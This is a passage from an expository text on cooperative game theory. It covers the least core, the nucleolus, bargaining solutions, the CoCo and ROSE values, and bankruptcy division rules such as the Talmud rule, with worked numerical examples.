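When the core is empty, we can still ask which division comes closest to stability. When it is large, we can ask which division is the most secure. The same method answers both questions. It starts from the excess of a coalition, which measures how strong a complaint the coalition has against a division x:

e(S, x) = v(S) − Σ xᵢ, summed over the members of S.

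A subgroup's excess is the amount its members would gain by leaving, so a negative excess means they would lose. The core is the set of efficient divisions in which no subgroup has a positive excess.

The least core allows every coalition except the grand coalition an excess of up to ε, where ε is the smallest value that any efficient division can meet. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes it as a classical way to extend the core. In the majority game, the three pairs' excesses always add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more. Only equal division keeps all three down to 1/3. Equal division is therefore stable if organising a breakaway uses up at least 1/3 of a pair's benefit.

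The least core may still contain many divisions. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them by making the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the cube pool this takes two steps.

1. The excess of agent 1 alone is 1 − x₁. The excess of agents 2 and 3 together is 125 − (216 − x₁) = x₁ − 91. These always add up to −90, so the larger is at least −45, and it is exactly −45 only if x₁ = 46. The other coalitions can all have lower excesses than this. The least core therefore gives agent 1 exactly 46, agent 2 anything from 53 to 98, and agent 3 the rest.
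2. Agents 2 and 3 have 170 to divide. Their individual excesses, 8 − x₂ and 27 − x₃, add up to −135, so the larger is smallest when both are −67.5. This gives agent 2 a share of 75.5 and agent 3 a share of 94.5. The two remaining pairs have lower excesses, so there is nothing left to adjust.

| Excess in the cube pool | Shapley value (40, 74, 102) | Nucleolus (46, 75.5, 94.5) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | −39 | −45 |
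| {2} | −66 | −67.5 |
| {3} | −75 | −67.5 |
| {1, 2} | −87 | −94.5 |
| {1, 3} | −78 | −76.5 |
| {2, 3} | −51 | −45 |

Agent 1 has the least to lose by leaving under the Shapley value, so the nucleolus gives it 6 more, at agent 3's expense.

Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, work through a game with an empty core. Three agents make nothing alone and 42 together, while the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} make 20, 30 and 40. These pair values add up to 90, but the pairs' shares of the 42 add up to only 84, because each agent belongs to two pairs. The division that minimizes the largest shortfall spreads the difference of 6 equally, leaving each pair 2 short and giving the agents 4, 14 and 24. The Shapley value gives them 9, 14 and 19, which leaves agents 2 and 3 together 7 short.

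Every game has exactly one nucleolus. If two divisions tied for best, the division halfway between them would have smaller excesses where the two differ, so neither could have been the best. The nucleolus is also in the core whenever the core is non-empty. Iñarra and colleagues therefore recommend it to anyone who wants the stability of the core and a single answer in every game. It also reproduces some puzzling divisions of estates in the Talmud.

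Sobolev characterised the nucleolus through consistency in a 1975 theorem, which Iñarra and colleagues also report. Suppose agent 3 leaves the cube pool with its 94.5, but agents 1 and 2 can still hire it at that price. They have 121.5 left to divide. Agent 1 can secure only 1, by working alone, because hiring agent 3 would lose money. Agent 2 can hire agent 3, make 125 and keep 30.5. Giving them these amounts and splitting the other 90 equally yields 46 and 75.5, the same as before, so neither has a reason to reopen the agreement. If agent 3 instead leaves with its Shapley value of 102, the same calculation gives the other two 46 and 68, rather than their Shapley values of 40 and 74.

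The nucleolus is the only rule that always gives a single answer, has this kind of consistency, ignores the agents' names, and adjusts the shares to match when the unit of account changes or an agent gets a fixed extra amount. But this result depends on how one defines the game that remains after an agent leaves. Under another definition, from Hart and Mas-Colell, the Shapley value is consistent and the nucleolus isn't.

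Counting complaints by coalition is also debatable. The nucleolus treats a loss of 45 to agent 1 as equal to a loss of 45 that agents 2 and 3 would share. If we divide each excess by the number of agents in the coalition before comparing, agent 1's share of the cube pool falls from 46 to 31. Both versions minimise the largest complaint, and both divisions are in the core, so we can't choose between them on stability alone.

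### Coalitions that split and merge

The core and the nucleolus don't describe how agents reach a stable arrangement. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026) models a process in which agents start in arbitrary groups and each group divides its own worth by the Shapley value. An agent gets a negative share if on average it reduces what its group can make, and it then has to leave and work alone. If anyone left in the group would still have a negative share, the whole group breaks up. Afterwards, any two groups merge if they can make more together than apart.

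Zhu and Han argue that, if no agent has negative worth on its own, the process reaches either a stable arrangement or a repeating cycle in finite time. In a stable arrangement, no shares are negative and no mergers are profitable. They illustrate this with one simulation of ten agents, in which a single split left three agents in a group and the other seven on their own. Nothing changed after that.

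This kind of stability is much weaker than the core. In the glove market, agents 1 and 3 can merge and take 1/2 each. Adding agent 2 wouldn't increase their output, so the process stops, even though agent 2 would take agent 1's place for less than 1/2. In the model, groups can merge and unwanted agents can leave, but no one can poach a partner from another group.

The proof also seems to have a gap, because it assumes that mergers don't create negative shares. Suppose agents 1 and 2 make 10 each alone and 20 together. Agent 3 makes nothing alone, and neither of the others makes anything when paired with it, but all three together make 21. Agent 3 should join the other two, because the total rises by 1, but its Shapley value is then −3, so it has to leave, and the merger becomes profitable again. Nobody had a negative share before the merger. The proof therefore doesn't cover games like this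 one, in which an agent can be worth including and still have a negative average contribution.

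## Split what agreement adds over disagreement

The core assumes that a subgroup can leave and keep what it makes, but in many negotiations no subgroup can make anything on its own. If a treaty needs every signature, for example, a single refusal leaves everyone where they started. Bargaining theory begins with this case. Each agent keeps what it would have had without an agreement (the disagreement point), and the agents share only the gain above that.

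John Nash formulated the problem in 1950, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets it out for n agents. The model has a set S of feasible payoff lists and a disagreement point d. All n agents must consent to any other outcome, but each of them can bring about d alone. The set S is convex, because agents who could agree on either of two outcomes could also agree to toss a coin between them. Three rules for choosing a point x in S are especially well known:

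- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (x₁ − d₁) × … × (xₙ − dₙ), with no agent below its disagreement payoff.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starts from each agent's aspiration aᵢ, the most it could get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point. Every agent gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain, aᵢ − dᵢ, and this fraction is as large as possible.
- The egalitarian solution gives every agent the same gain, xᵢ − dᵢ, again as large as possible.

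With transferable utility, all three give each agent its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. In the cube pool, the agents get 61, 68 and 87.

### Comparing one agent's gain with another's

The rules can differ when agents can't pay one another. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on the Union's goods. The candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. Both get a payoff of 0 if the talks fail.

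| Candidate's payoff | Union's payoff | Nash tariff | Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff | Egalitarian tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 − t | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| √t | 1 − t | 1/3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| t | 2(1 − t) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The candidate in the second row is risk-averse, valuing a certain tariff of 1/4 as much as an even chance of 0 or 1. All three rules then give it a lower tariff. This holds generally for two agents under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a result Kıbrıs credits to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler. It makes sense as a prediction, since an agent that fears a breakdown will settle for less, but it is harder to defend as fair, especially if the agent fears a breakdown because it is poor.

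The third row doubles the Union's payoffs, which doesn't change its preferences. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same tariff as before because they are scale invariant. The egalitarian solution moves the tariff to 2/3 because it treats a unit of the Union's payoff as equal to a unit of the candidate's. Unlike the other two, it therefore requires utilities to be comparable between agents.

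Whether this counts against the egalitarian solution depends on what the payoffs measure. If they only record which lotteries each agent prefers, the units are arbitrary and shouldn't affect the outcome. If they measure well-being, a scale-invariant rule ignores relevant information. When two people choose a restaurant, such a rule gives the one with a mild preference as much say as the one who would be miserable at the other's choice.

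### The axioms behind the three solutions

Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Contraction independence means that the agents should keep their agreement if some of the other options disappear.

To prove this, we can rescale the payoffs so that d is zero and the Nash solution is (1, …, 1). No feasible list can then add up to more than n, because moving slightly towards such a list would raise the product. So S fits inside a larger, symmetric problem whose payoffs add up to n or less. Efficiency and symmetry require (1, …, 1) in the larger problem, and contraction independence requires the same answer in S. Without symmetry, the axioms also allow weighted versions, in which each gain has an exponent that represents the agent's bargaining power.

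Contraction independence is the controversial axiom. Suppose another treaty caps the tariff in the first row of the table at 1/2. The Nash solution remains 1/2, which is now the best outcome the candidate can get. But the candidate can no longer offer to give up tariffs above 1/2 in exchange for concessions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lowers the tariff to 1/3, so that each side gets two thirds of its best possible gain.

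For two agents, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only one that satisfies Nash's first three axioms and individual monotonicity, which requires that new options never hurt an agent if they leave the other's aspiration unchanged. The Nash solution violates individual monotonicity, while the egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, that no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows. It is the only solution that combines this stronger condition with symmetry, indifference to constants added to the payoffs, and a weaker kind of efficiency, which requires only that no other outcome make *every* agent better off.

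### A third agent and a wasted half

An example with three agents shows the weakness of this kind of efficiency. Suppose agents 1 and 2 must share one unit, while agent 3 can have up to one unit of something the others can't use. The feasible payoffs (x, y, z) satisfy x + y ≤ 1 and z ≤ 1, and everyone gets zero without an agreement.

The Nash solution is (1/2, 1/2, 1). Under the other two rules, all three agents' gains rise together until agents 1 and 2 have nothing left to share, at 1/2 each. Agent 3 must stop there too, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and leaves half a unit unused. This outcome is weakly efficient because no alternative makes all three better off, but agent 3 could receive the other half without making anyone else worse off.

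*An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (Roth, 1979) proves that this flaw isn't limited to one formula. With three or more agents, no rule is efficient, symmetric and restrictedly monotonic. Restricted monotonicity means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows and all aspirations stay the same. In the problem above, any efficient rule gives agent 3 a full unit. If the feasible set grows to include every list in which no agent gets more than 1 and the total is at most 2, each agent's aspiration is still 1. The new problem is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each agent 2/3, and agent 3 loses a third of a unit.

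(Roth's version doesn't let agents throw utility away, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then does even worse. It leaves all three with nothing.)

*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar, 2015) shows that dropping symmetry doesn't help. With three agents, consider three problems in which a different agent has the separate unit each time. Efficiency gives that agent 1 in each problem. The enlarged problem contains all three problems and leaves every aspiration at 1, so restricted monotonicity would require giving every agent 1, but there are only 2 units to hand out.

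So avoiding waste means accepting that an agent may sometimes lose when more becomes possible. In Roth's example the loss seems easy to accept. Agent 3 could take a full unit at first because nobody else had a use for it, but in the larger problem the last third of that unit would come at the others' expense. Imai's 1983 variant of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution avoids waste by continuing to raise the other agents once the worst-off can rise no further, which gives (1/2, 1/2, 1) in the original problem.

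### What smaller groups could do

All of these rules ignore partial coalitions. In the glove market, no agent can make anything alone, so the bargaining solutions give each of the three a third. The Shapley value and the core give agent 3 more because it owns the scarce right glove. Under the bargaining solutions, agents 1 and 3 together get 2/3, although they could produce a benefit of 1 without agent 2.

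Roth points out that most two-person cooperative games can be treated as bargaining problems, but that with more players, bargaining problems are only a subclass of cooperative games. A bargaining solution for three agents is reasonable if no pair can achieve anything alone, as with a treaty that needs all three signatures. Otherwise it leaves out what pairs can achieve without the third agent, which the agents would certainly bring up.

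*Bargaining and value* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 1996) connects the two approaches through a random-proposer procedure. The procedure yields the Shapley value when utility is transferable. In a pure bargaining problem, it leads to the Nash solution as the risk that a rejected proposer has to leave becomes small.

The tariff negotiation with a risk-averse candidate shows why. If a rejected proposer has to leave, the negotiation ends and both sides get 0. Each side therefore offers the other just enough that rejecting isn't worth the risk. If the chance of having to leave is 10%, the Union proposes a tariff of 0.27 and the candidate proposes 0.40. If it is 1%, they propose 0.327 and 0.340. Whatever the risk, the product of the two payoffs is the same under both proposals. As the risk shrinks, the proposals converge from either side on the tariff that maximizes this product, 1/3.

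*Bargaining and value* also covers games in which partial coalitions matter and agents can't transfer utility. In these games, the procedure yields Maschler and Owen's consistent value, one of the rival extensions of the Shapley value. Within a certain class of variations on the procedure, any that gives the Shapley value when agents can transfer utility must give the consistent value when they can't. This result provides an argument for the consistent value that the axioms alone didn't supply.

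Convergence to the Nash solution can depend on the shape of the feasible set. *Multilateral non cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* proves convergence for a model of many-agent bargaining if the surface of efficient outcomes is differentiable, which roughly means that it has no corners or edges. In the bargaining problem with agent 3's separate unit, this surface has a sharp edge exactly at the Nash solution, so the theorem doesn't cover that problem.

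### Whether the power to harm should raise a share

A bargaining problem specifies what each agent gets if they disagree, but not why they would get it. An agent that would be left with −6 may be unlucky, or someone may be threatening it. The Nash solution treats both cases alike, since it uses only the payoffs. If the agents know that they will apply the Nash solution, each has a reason to arrange for disagreement to hurt the other more than itself.

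Nash later studied this problem in a model where two players choose their threats before they bargain. His model inspired Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (2010), which allows any number of players and has proposers commit to threats. They again find links to the Shapley value when utility is transferable. They also show that when it is not, a list of what each coalition can achieve may not adequately describe the game, even in standard exchange economies.

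The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, makes the role of threats explicit. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced it for two agents who can choose actions and pay each other. It divides the game into a cooperative part, where both receive the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, where each receives half its lead over the other. If A and B are the two payoffs, then

A's CoCo value = ½ max(A + B) + ½ val(A − B).

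The first term is half the greatest total. In the second, val(A − B) is the lead that A can guarantee when B tries to minimise it. B's value is the first term minus the second.

Suppose two agents can share 10 if they agree. If they don't, they get nothing, and A can also make B lose 6 without losing anything itself. The cooperative part gives each of them 5. In the competitive part, A can put itself 6 ahead of B by doing the damage, so half of that lead, 3, moves from B to A. A gets 8 and B gets 2, although A never has to carry out the threat. If the damage were 20, A would get 15 and B would get −5. B would then receive none of the 10 and give A another 5 to avoid the damage.

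But an action can hurt someone else without being extortion. In a standard example, Alice and Bob can each sell hot dogs at the beach or the airport. The beach has twice as many customers, Alice is twice as efficient as Bob, and they each sell half as much if they choose the same place.

| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the beach | 100, 50 | 200, 50 |
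| Alice at the airport | 100, 100 | 50, 25 |

Alice and Bob earn the most together, 250, when Alice sells at the beach and Bob sells at the airport. In the competitive part, both go to the beach and Alice earns 50 more than Bob. Her CoCo value is half their combined earnings plus half her lead, 125 + 25 = 150, and Bob's is 125 − 25 = 100. Alice therefore pays Bob 50 to go to the airport. Bob would cost her 100 by selling at the beach, but he has as much right to be there as she does, and few people would object to his being paid something to stay away.

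With more agents, each coalition S plays a game against everyone else, and the value of this game replaces v(S) − v(N∖S) in a rearranged Shapley formula. When no coalition can affect outsiders, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. The CoCo value is also closely related to the Nash solution. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies a similar decomposition to bargaining problems and derives an axiom that, among scale-invariant rules, only the Nash solution satisfies.

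For two agents, the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a particular list of attractive properties. The most important here is action monotonicity, which means that an agent never loses by gaining another option. This property makes the rule vulnerable to threats, because a more destructive weapon is another option, and the rule rewards an agent for having it in proportion to the damage it could do.

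One defence is that our distaste for such threats comes from empathy and from existing moral agreements. If we included these in the agents' payoffs and disagreement point, we would object to much less. This may be right for a theory that predicts what ruthless negotiators will do. But agents also respond to the rule they expect. If everyone knows that an arbitrator will use the CoCo value, agents gain by building weapons that would have been useless under another rule.

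### The ROSE value

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as an alternative. Like the CoCo value, it is efficient, lets agents pay each other, and doesn't change if an agent gains a duplicate of an existing option. Diffractor also wanted it to have three further properties:

- Security: no agent gets less than it could guarantee alone, whatever the others did.
- Continuity: a tiny change in payoffs has only a tiny effect on the division.
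- Threat resistance: giving agents costless buttons that destroy a fixed amount of someone else's utility changes nothing, however large the amount.

One way to resist threats is to assume that without a deal, each agent would do what is best for itself, and then to split the remaining surplus equally. This rule fails continuity, because a change of a few cents in an agent's preferences can halve its share. Suppose A can only make payments, while B chooses between an action that gives A 10 and B 5, and one that gives A nothing and B 5.01. Without a deal, B would choose the second, so an equal split of the surplus gives B about 10. If B instead liked the first action a cent more than the second, there would be no surplus to split and B would get about 5.

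In Diffractor's solution, A pays B just enough to make it choose the better action. B ends up with 5.01, the most it could get without payments, and A gets 9.99. In general, when only B can act, B gets this maximum, m, and A gets T − m, where T is the greatest possible total payoff.

If we also assume that B never loses by gaining an option, we can prove that no other rule works in this case.

1. Start with a game in which B has only the actions that give A at least T − m, plus an extra one that gives A exactly T − m and B exactly m. By security, those must be their shares.
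2. Add buttons that let B destroy any amount of either agent's utility. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same.
3. Add B's remaining original actions. Each could be imitated by taking the extra action and destroying some utility, so these are duplicates and change nothing.
4. Remove the buttons and the extra action, which leaves the original game. B has lost options, so it can't get more than m. It can still guarantee m with its favourite action, so it gets exactly m, and A gets the rest by efficiency.

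When both agents can act, the rule imagines each of them moving first half the time. The first agent, i, chooses an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that gives the greatest total. The most that i can extract like this is

eᵢ = max over i's actions of [max(Uᵢ + Uⱼ) − max Uⱼ],

where both inner maxima are over j's responses. The second agent then offers to switch to the best outcome overall, guarantees i its eᵢ, and keeps what remains of T. Averaging over who goes first gives

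i's ROSE value = ½T + ½(eᵢ − eⱼ).

The formula looks like the CoCo value, but it uses how much each agent can extract instead of how much harm it can inflict. Suppose A and B get the 10 only if both name the same division of it. If either agent moves first, it can claim all 10, because the other can't do better by refusing. Now suppose A also has a button that lowers B's payoff by 6. Pressing it would lower both the total and B's best-response payoff by 6, so A could still extract only 10. The ROSE value is therefore 5 each, with or without the button.

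In the hot dog example, Alice can extract 200 by moving first and Bob can extract 100. She gets 175 and he gets 75, compared with 150 and 100 under the CoCo value. Alice still pays Bob to stay away from the beach, but she pays 25 instead of 50.

### More than two agents

Diffractor first extended the rule in the same way as the CoCo value, by treating each coalition and its opponents as two big agents, finding what the coalition would get, and calculating Shapley values from the results. This extension violated security.

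In Diffractor's counterexample, nine people share a house with a bomb, which counts as a tenth agent. The bomb's payoff is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. An explosion would reduce everyone else's much larger payoffs to zero. The bomb can guarantee itself 0 by exploding, so it needs a transfer of 1 to stay intact. But unless the bomb joins first or last, the coalition it joins must provide this transfer instead of the coalition's opponents, so the bomb's marginal contribution is −1 rather than 0. With ten agents, its Shapley value is therefore −0.8, which is too little to prevent the explosion.

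The repaired version drops the contest between two teams. The agents move in a random order, and each extracts what it can from those who come after. ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". To calculate the payments for a given order, write V(a:b) for what agents a to b can get together, once everyone before b has chosen an action. For the last agent, V(a:n) is the greatest total payoff that its choice can give to agents a to n. For earlier agents, we work backwards:

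V(a:b) = max over b's actions of [V(a:b+1) − V(b+1:b+1)].

The subtracted term is what the next agent could get for itself, so it is what that agent must receive in return for cooperating. Agent b's payment is the difference between the highest values of V(1:b) and V(1:b−1) that the earlier agents' choices allow. An agent's ROSE value is its average payment over all orders of the agents.

In the house, the bomb now gets 0 in every order. One housemate next to it in the order loses 1, so each of the nine loses about 0.11 on average.

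Diffractor proves that this version is efficient, symmetric, continuous and resistant to destruction buttons, and that it always satisfies security. An agent with no effect on anything gets nothing, and the value of two independent games is the sum of their values. However, extra options are certain to help an agent only when it moves first. Diffractor also had no fully satisfying set of axioms that singles out the ROSE value, except in the case where just one agent can act.

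### Conditional threats and cheap bread

A destruction button does the same damage whatever the victim does, but most real threats are conditional, and Diffractor acknowledges that some of these raise the threatener's ROSE value. Suppose B chooses between X, which gives A nothing and B 10, and Y, which gives each of them 4. The ROSE value gives A nothing. A device that lowers B's payoff by 10 whichever option B chooses doesn't help A. But if A can set a device that lowers B's payoff by 10 only if B chooses X, then B's best response is Y, so A can get 4 when it moves first. A's ROSE value rises to 2, and B's falls to 8.

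Making the device ten times as destructive wouldn't raise A's share, because A can't use this kind of threat to get more than the best payoff the game already offered it. That is still a big improvement on the CoCo value, under which worse threats can bring ever larger rewards. Diffractor later reported another candidate that provably avoids the problem, though much about it still needs checking.

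When agents can't pay one another, Diffractor uses the trade-off between their utilities at a proposed outcome as an exchange rate. With two agents, the outcome is a ROSE solution if both concede equal amounts from their aspirations, measured at this rate. The Nash solution instead requires equal gains over disagreement, measured at the same kind of rate.

Changing the disagreement point therefore affects a ROSE solution only if it changes somebody's aspiration. In the tariff negotiation with a risk-averse candidate, lowering the candidate's disagreement utility from 0 to −1 reduces the Nash tariff from 1/3 to 1/9 but leaves the ROSE tariff at 4/9.

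A drawback of this independence is that there may be several solutions. Suppose two agents can reach the payoffs (0, 1), (0.6, 0.9), (0.9, 0.6), (1, 0) and any lottery over these, and both get zero if they disagree. The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). This is also a ROSE solution, but so are (0.5, 0.92) and (0.92, 0.5), and each agent will argue for the one it likes best. Diffractor suggests that they could bargain again over which solution to use, repeating this until the remaining differences are tiny, but admits that the idea is not fully specified.

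One reader raised a more practical objection. Suppose a baker has baked a loaf, has no use for it, and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. By the ROSE value, Alice needs to pay only a cent, however hungry she is. If they negotiate before the baker spends $1 on ingredients, she pays $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want the bread, she can promise to pay $2.02 if she does. The baker covers the cost of ingredients but never makes a real profit.

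The objection shows how hard it is to distinguish a threat from an ordinary refusal to sell. Throwing the bread away hurts Alice and does nothing for the baker, just as pressing a destruction button would. But the result depends on how we describe the sale. If the bread changes hands only when both name the same price, each of them could claim the whole gain by moving first, and the ROSE value splits it equally. A loaf worth $5 to Alice would then cost her $2.50 instead of a cent. The two descriptions differ only in whether the baker can insist on a price.

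## Divide according to claims

When a firm goes bankrupt, it owes each creditor a definite sum, and the court has to turn these debts into shares of the remaining money. Few people would give one creditor a larger share just because it could hold out longer, although this would help it in bargaining. More generally, we can think of agents as coming to a division with prior claims. Each claim is a number fixed in advance, and the shares should depend only on these numbers and the amount available.

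In *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, Thomson (2014) dates the formal study of this idea to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. A claims problem consists of an amount E and a claim cᵢ for each agent i, where the claims add up to at least E. A division rule must hand out exactly E and give each agent between zero and its full claim. Four rules have received most of the attention. In each, λ is chosen so that the shares add up to E.

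- The proportional rule gives agent i λcᵢ, so everyone gets the same fraction of its claim.
- Constrained equal awards gives agent i min(cᵢ, λ). Everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than its claim.
- Constrained equal losses gives agent i max(cᵢ − λ, 0). Everyone falls short by the same amount, except that nobody has to pay in.
- The Talmud rule gives agent i min(cᵢ/2, λ) if E is at most half the total of the claims, and cᵢ − min(cᵢ/2, λ) otherwise. It therefore equalises awards when E is small and losses when E is large, with half of each claim as the limit.

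| Shares for claims of 100, 200 and 300 | Estate of 100 | Estate of 200 | Estate of 300 | Estate of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 16.7, 33.3, 50 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 50, 100, 150 | 66.7, 133.3, 200 |
| Constrained equal awards | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 150, 150 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0, 0, 100 | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 100, 200 | 33.3, 133.3, 233.3 |
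| Talmud | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 125, 225 |

The same model covers taxation, with incomes as the claims and the cost of a public project as E. Because the shares are now payments, a rule that favors small creditors puts a heavier burden on low earners. Suppose incomes are 100, 200 and 300 and the cost is 200. Under constrained equal awards, everyone pays 66.7 and the poorest keeps 33.3. Under constrained equal losses, they pay 0, 50 and 150, and keep 100, 150 and 150.

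### Three widows and a garment

The Talmud rule gets its name from a passage in the Mishna, the legal text on which the Talmud comments. A man dies owing his three widows 100, 200 and 300 under their marriage contracts. For estates of 100, 200 and 300, the passage prescribes the first three divisions in the bottom row of the table. The first is equal and the third is proportional, but the second, 50, 75 and 75, doesn't seem to fit either principle. Commentators struggled to explain it for nearly two thousand years, and one modern scholar blamed copying errors.

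Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, first noticed that each of the three divisions is the nucleolus of a certain game. They then looked for a reason that the rabbis who compiled the Mishna could have had, and found it in another passage, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and gets three quarters, and the other claims half and gets one quarter. The second person concedes half the garment to the first, so they dispute only the other half, which they split equally.

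For two agents i and j, this contested-garment principle gives agent i

max(E − cⱼ, 0) + ½ [E − max(E − cᵢ, 0) − max(E − cⱼ, 0)].

The first term is the amount j concedes, and the bracket is the contested amount. With claims of 100 and 200 on an estate of 125, the smaller claimant concedes 25 and the two split the other 100 equally, so the smaller claimant gets 50 and the larger gets 75.

Aumann and Maschler extend the principle to more agents by requiring any two of them to divide their combined share according to it. The puzzling division of 200 passes this test. Widows 1 and 2 have 125 together, which the principle divides into 50 and 75. Widows 1 and 3 also have 125, with the same result. Widows 2 and 3 have 150, which both claim in full, so they get 75 each. Equal division fails the test, because widows 1 and 2 would have 133.3 together, which the principle divides into 50 and 83.3.

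Every claims problem has exactly one division that passes the test. To show that there is at least one, Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, imagines linked vessels. Each agent has a vessel shaped like an hourglass, with room for half its claim in the lower part and half in the upper part. The vessels are equally tall and wide, so vessels for smaller claims have longer necks, which hold almost nothing. Aumann connects the vessels at the bottom and pours in the estate as a liquid, which reaches the same level in all of them.

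With two vessels, the liquid first divides equally. Once the lower part of the smaller vessel is full, only the larger one takes in more, until the level reaches the upper part of the smaller vessel. After that, both take in equal amounts. The resulting shares are those given by the contested-garment principle. With more vessels, any two still have the same level, so every pair divides its total by that principle.

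There can't be a second such division. If there were, some agent i would get more in the second than in the first, and some agent j would get less. Suppose i and j together get at least as much in the second division as in the first. The garment principle never gives anyone less from a larger total, so j can't get less, which is a contradiction. If i and j together get less in the second division, then i can't get more, for the same reason, which is also a contradiction.

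### The game behind the Talmud rule

Aumann and Maschler turn a claims problem into a game by asking what a coalition could get without going to court. It could pay everyone else's claims in full and keep whatever remained:

v(S) = max(E − Σ cⱼ, 0), summed over the agents j outside S.

With an estate of 200, {2, 3} is the only coalition worth anything, apart from all three widows together. It can pay widow 1 her 100 and keep 100. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint, or excess, as small as possible, and then the next largest. If widow 1 gets x₁, her excess is −x₁, and the other two together have an excess of 100 − (200 − x₁) = x₁ − 100. These add up to −100, so the larger is smallest when they are equal, at x₁ = 50. Widows 2 and 3 then have 150 to divide, and the larger of their individual excesses is smallest when they get 75 each.

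The nucleolus matches the Talmud rule in every claims problem. With two agents, i's stand-alone worth is max(E − cⱼ, 0), which is what j concedes. The nucleolus gives each agent its stand-alone worth plus half the surplus, which is the garment principle. With more agents, the nucleolus still divides any two agents' total in this way, after allowing for what they could do by hiring the others at their agreed shares. Aumann and Maschler prove that the game left for these two agents is the game for the claims problem of dividing their total between them. The nucleolus therefore follows the garment principle for every pair, and only the Talmud rule's division does that.

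Other solutions lead to other rules, as Grabisch (2021) explains in *Cooperative Game Theory*. The Shapley value of the game is each agent's average payment over all orders of arrival, when agents are paid in full as they arrive until the money runs out. The widows would get 33.3, 83.3 and 83.3 from an estate of 200. If we treat the claims problem as a bargaining problem in which everyone gets nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution is constrained equal awards. The core contains every division that gives each agent between zero and its full claim, so it doesn't help us choose among them.

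However, no solution that uses only this game can produce the proportional rule. Cutting widow 3's claim from 300 to 200 leaves the worth of every coalition unchanged, since the estate is only 200, but it changes the proportional shares from 33.3, 66.7 and 100 to 40, 80 and 80. Aumann and Maschler think it reasonable to disregard the part of a debt that exceeds the whole estate, because nobody can get more than there is. Creditors owed 100 and 1,000 then get 50 each from an estate of 100. Proportional division instead pays every dollar of debt at the same rate.

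Some Talmudic authorities rejected the comparison with the garment on other grounds. The two people holding it can't both be right, whereas all the debts in a bankruptcy are valid. Aumann and Maschler reply that it isn't clear why this difference should matter. But an equal split of the contested part makes sense for the garment because nobody knows who is telling the truth. That reason doesn't apply if both debts are certain, so the equal split needs a different justification.

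They offer another reason, based on a Talmudic principle that more than half is like the whole. A creditor who recovers less than half of a debt tends to write it off and regard any payment as a gain, while one who recovers more than half thinks about the loss. It would be unfair for some creditors to recover more than half and others less. The Talmud rule prevents this by equalising awards below the halfway point and losses above it. This argument relies on a psychological claim that may not hold for creditors who keep accounts.

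### Axioms that separate the rules

All four rules are continuous in the estate and the claims. They are also consistent, meaning that if some agents leave with their shares and the others apply the same rule to what remains, nobody's share changes. The rule based on the Shapley value isn't consistent. From an estate of 200, it gives 33.3 to widow 1 and 83.3 to widow 2, but if these two apply it to their total of 116.7, they get 50 and 66.7.

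A rule is self-dual if it divides losses the same way it divides awards. An estate of 400 leaves the widows 200 short. The Talmud rule divides this loss into 50, 75 and 75, the same way it divides an estate of 200. The proportional rule is also self-dual. Constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses are not, because each divides losses the way the other divides awards.

Composition concerns payments in stages. Suppose a court has paid out 300 and then finds another 100. It could start again with 400, or it could let the first payment stand and divide the 100 according to what the widows are still owed. Composition up requires both methods to give the same result. (Composition down is the corresponding condition for an estate that turns out smaller than expected, with the promised shares as the new claims.)

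The Talmud rule fails this test. Redividing the whole estate gives 50, 125 and 225, but dividing only the extra 100 among the remaining claims of 50, 100 and 150 gives totals of 75, 137.5 and 187.5. The halfway point changes when the court reduces the claims by the amounts already paid, so the widows would fight over which procedure to use.

| Property | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Talmud |
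|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-duality | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Composition up and down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

*Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods* (2000) combines consistency and both kinds of composition with scale invariance, which requires the shares to double if the estate and all the claims double. Only the proportional, constrained equal awards and constrained equal losses rules satisfy all of these and treat equal claims equally. Of the three, only the proportional rule is self-dual. It is also the rule under which agents can't gain by moving claims among themselves.

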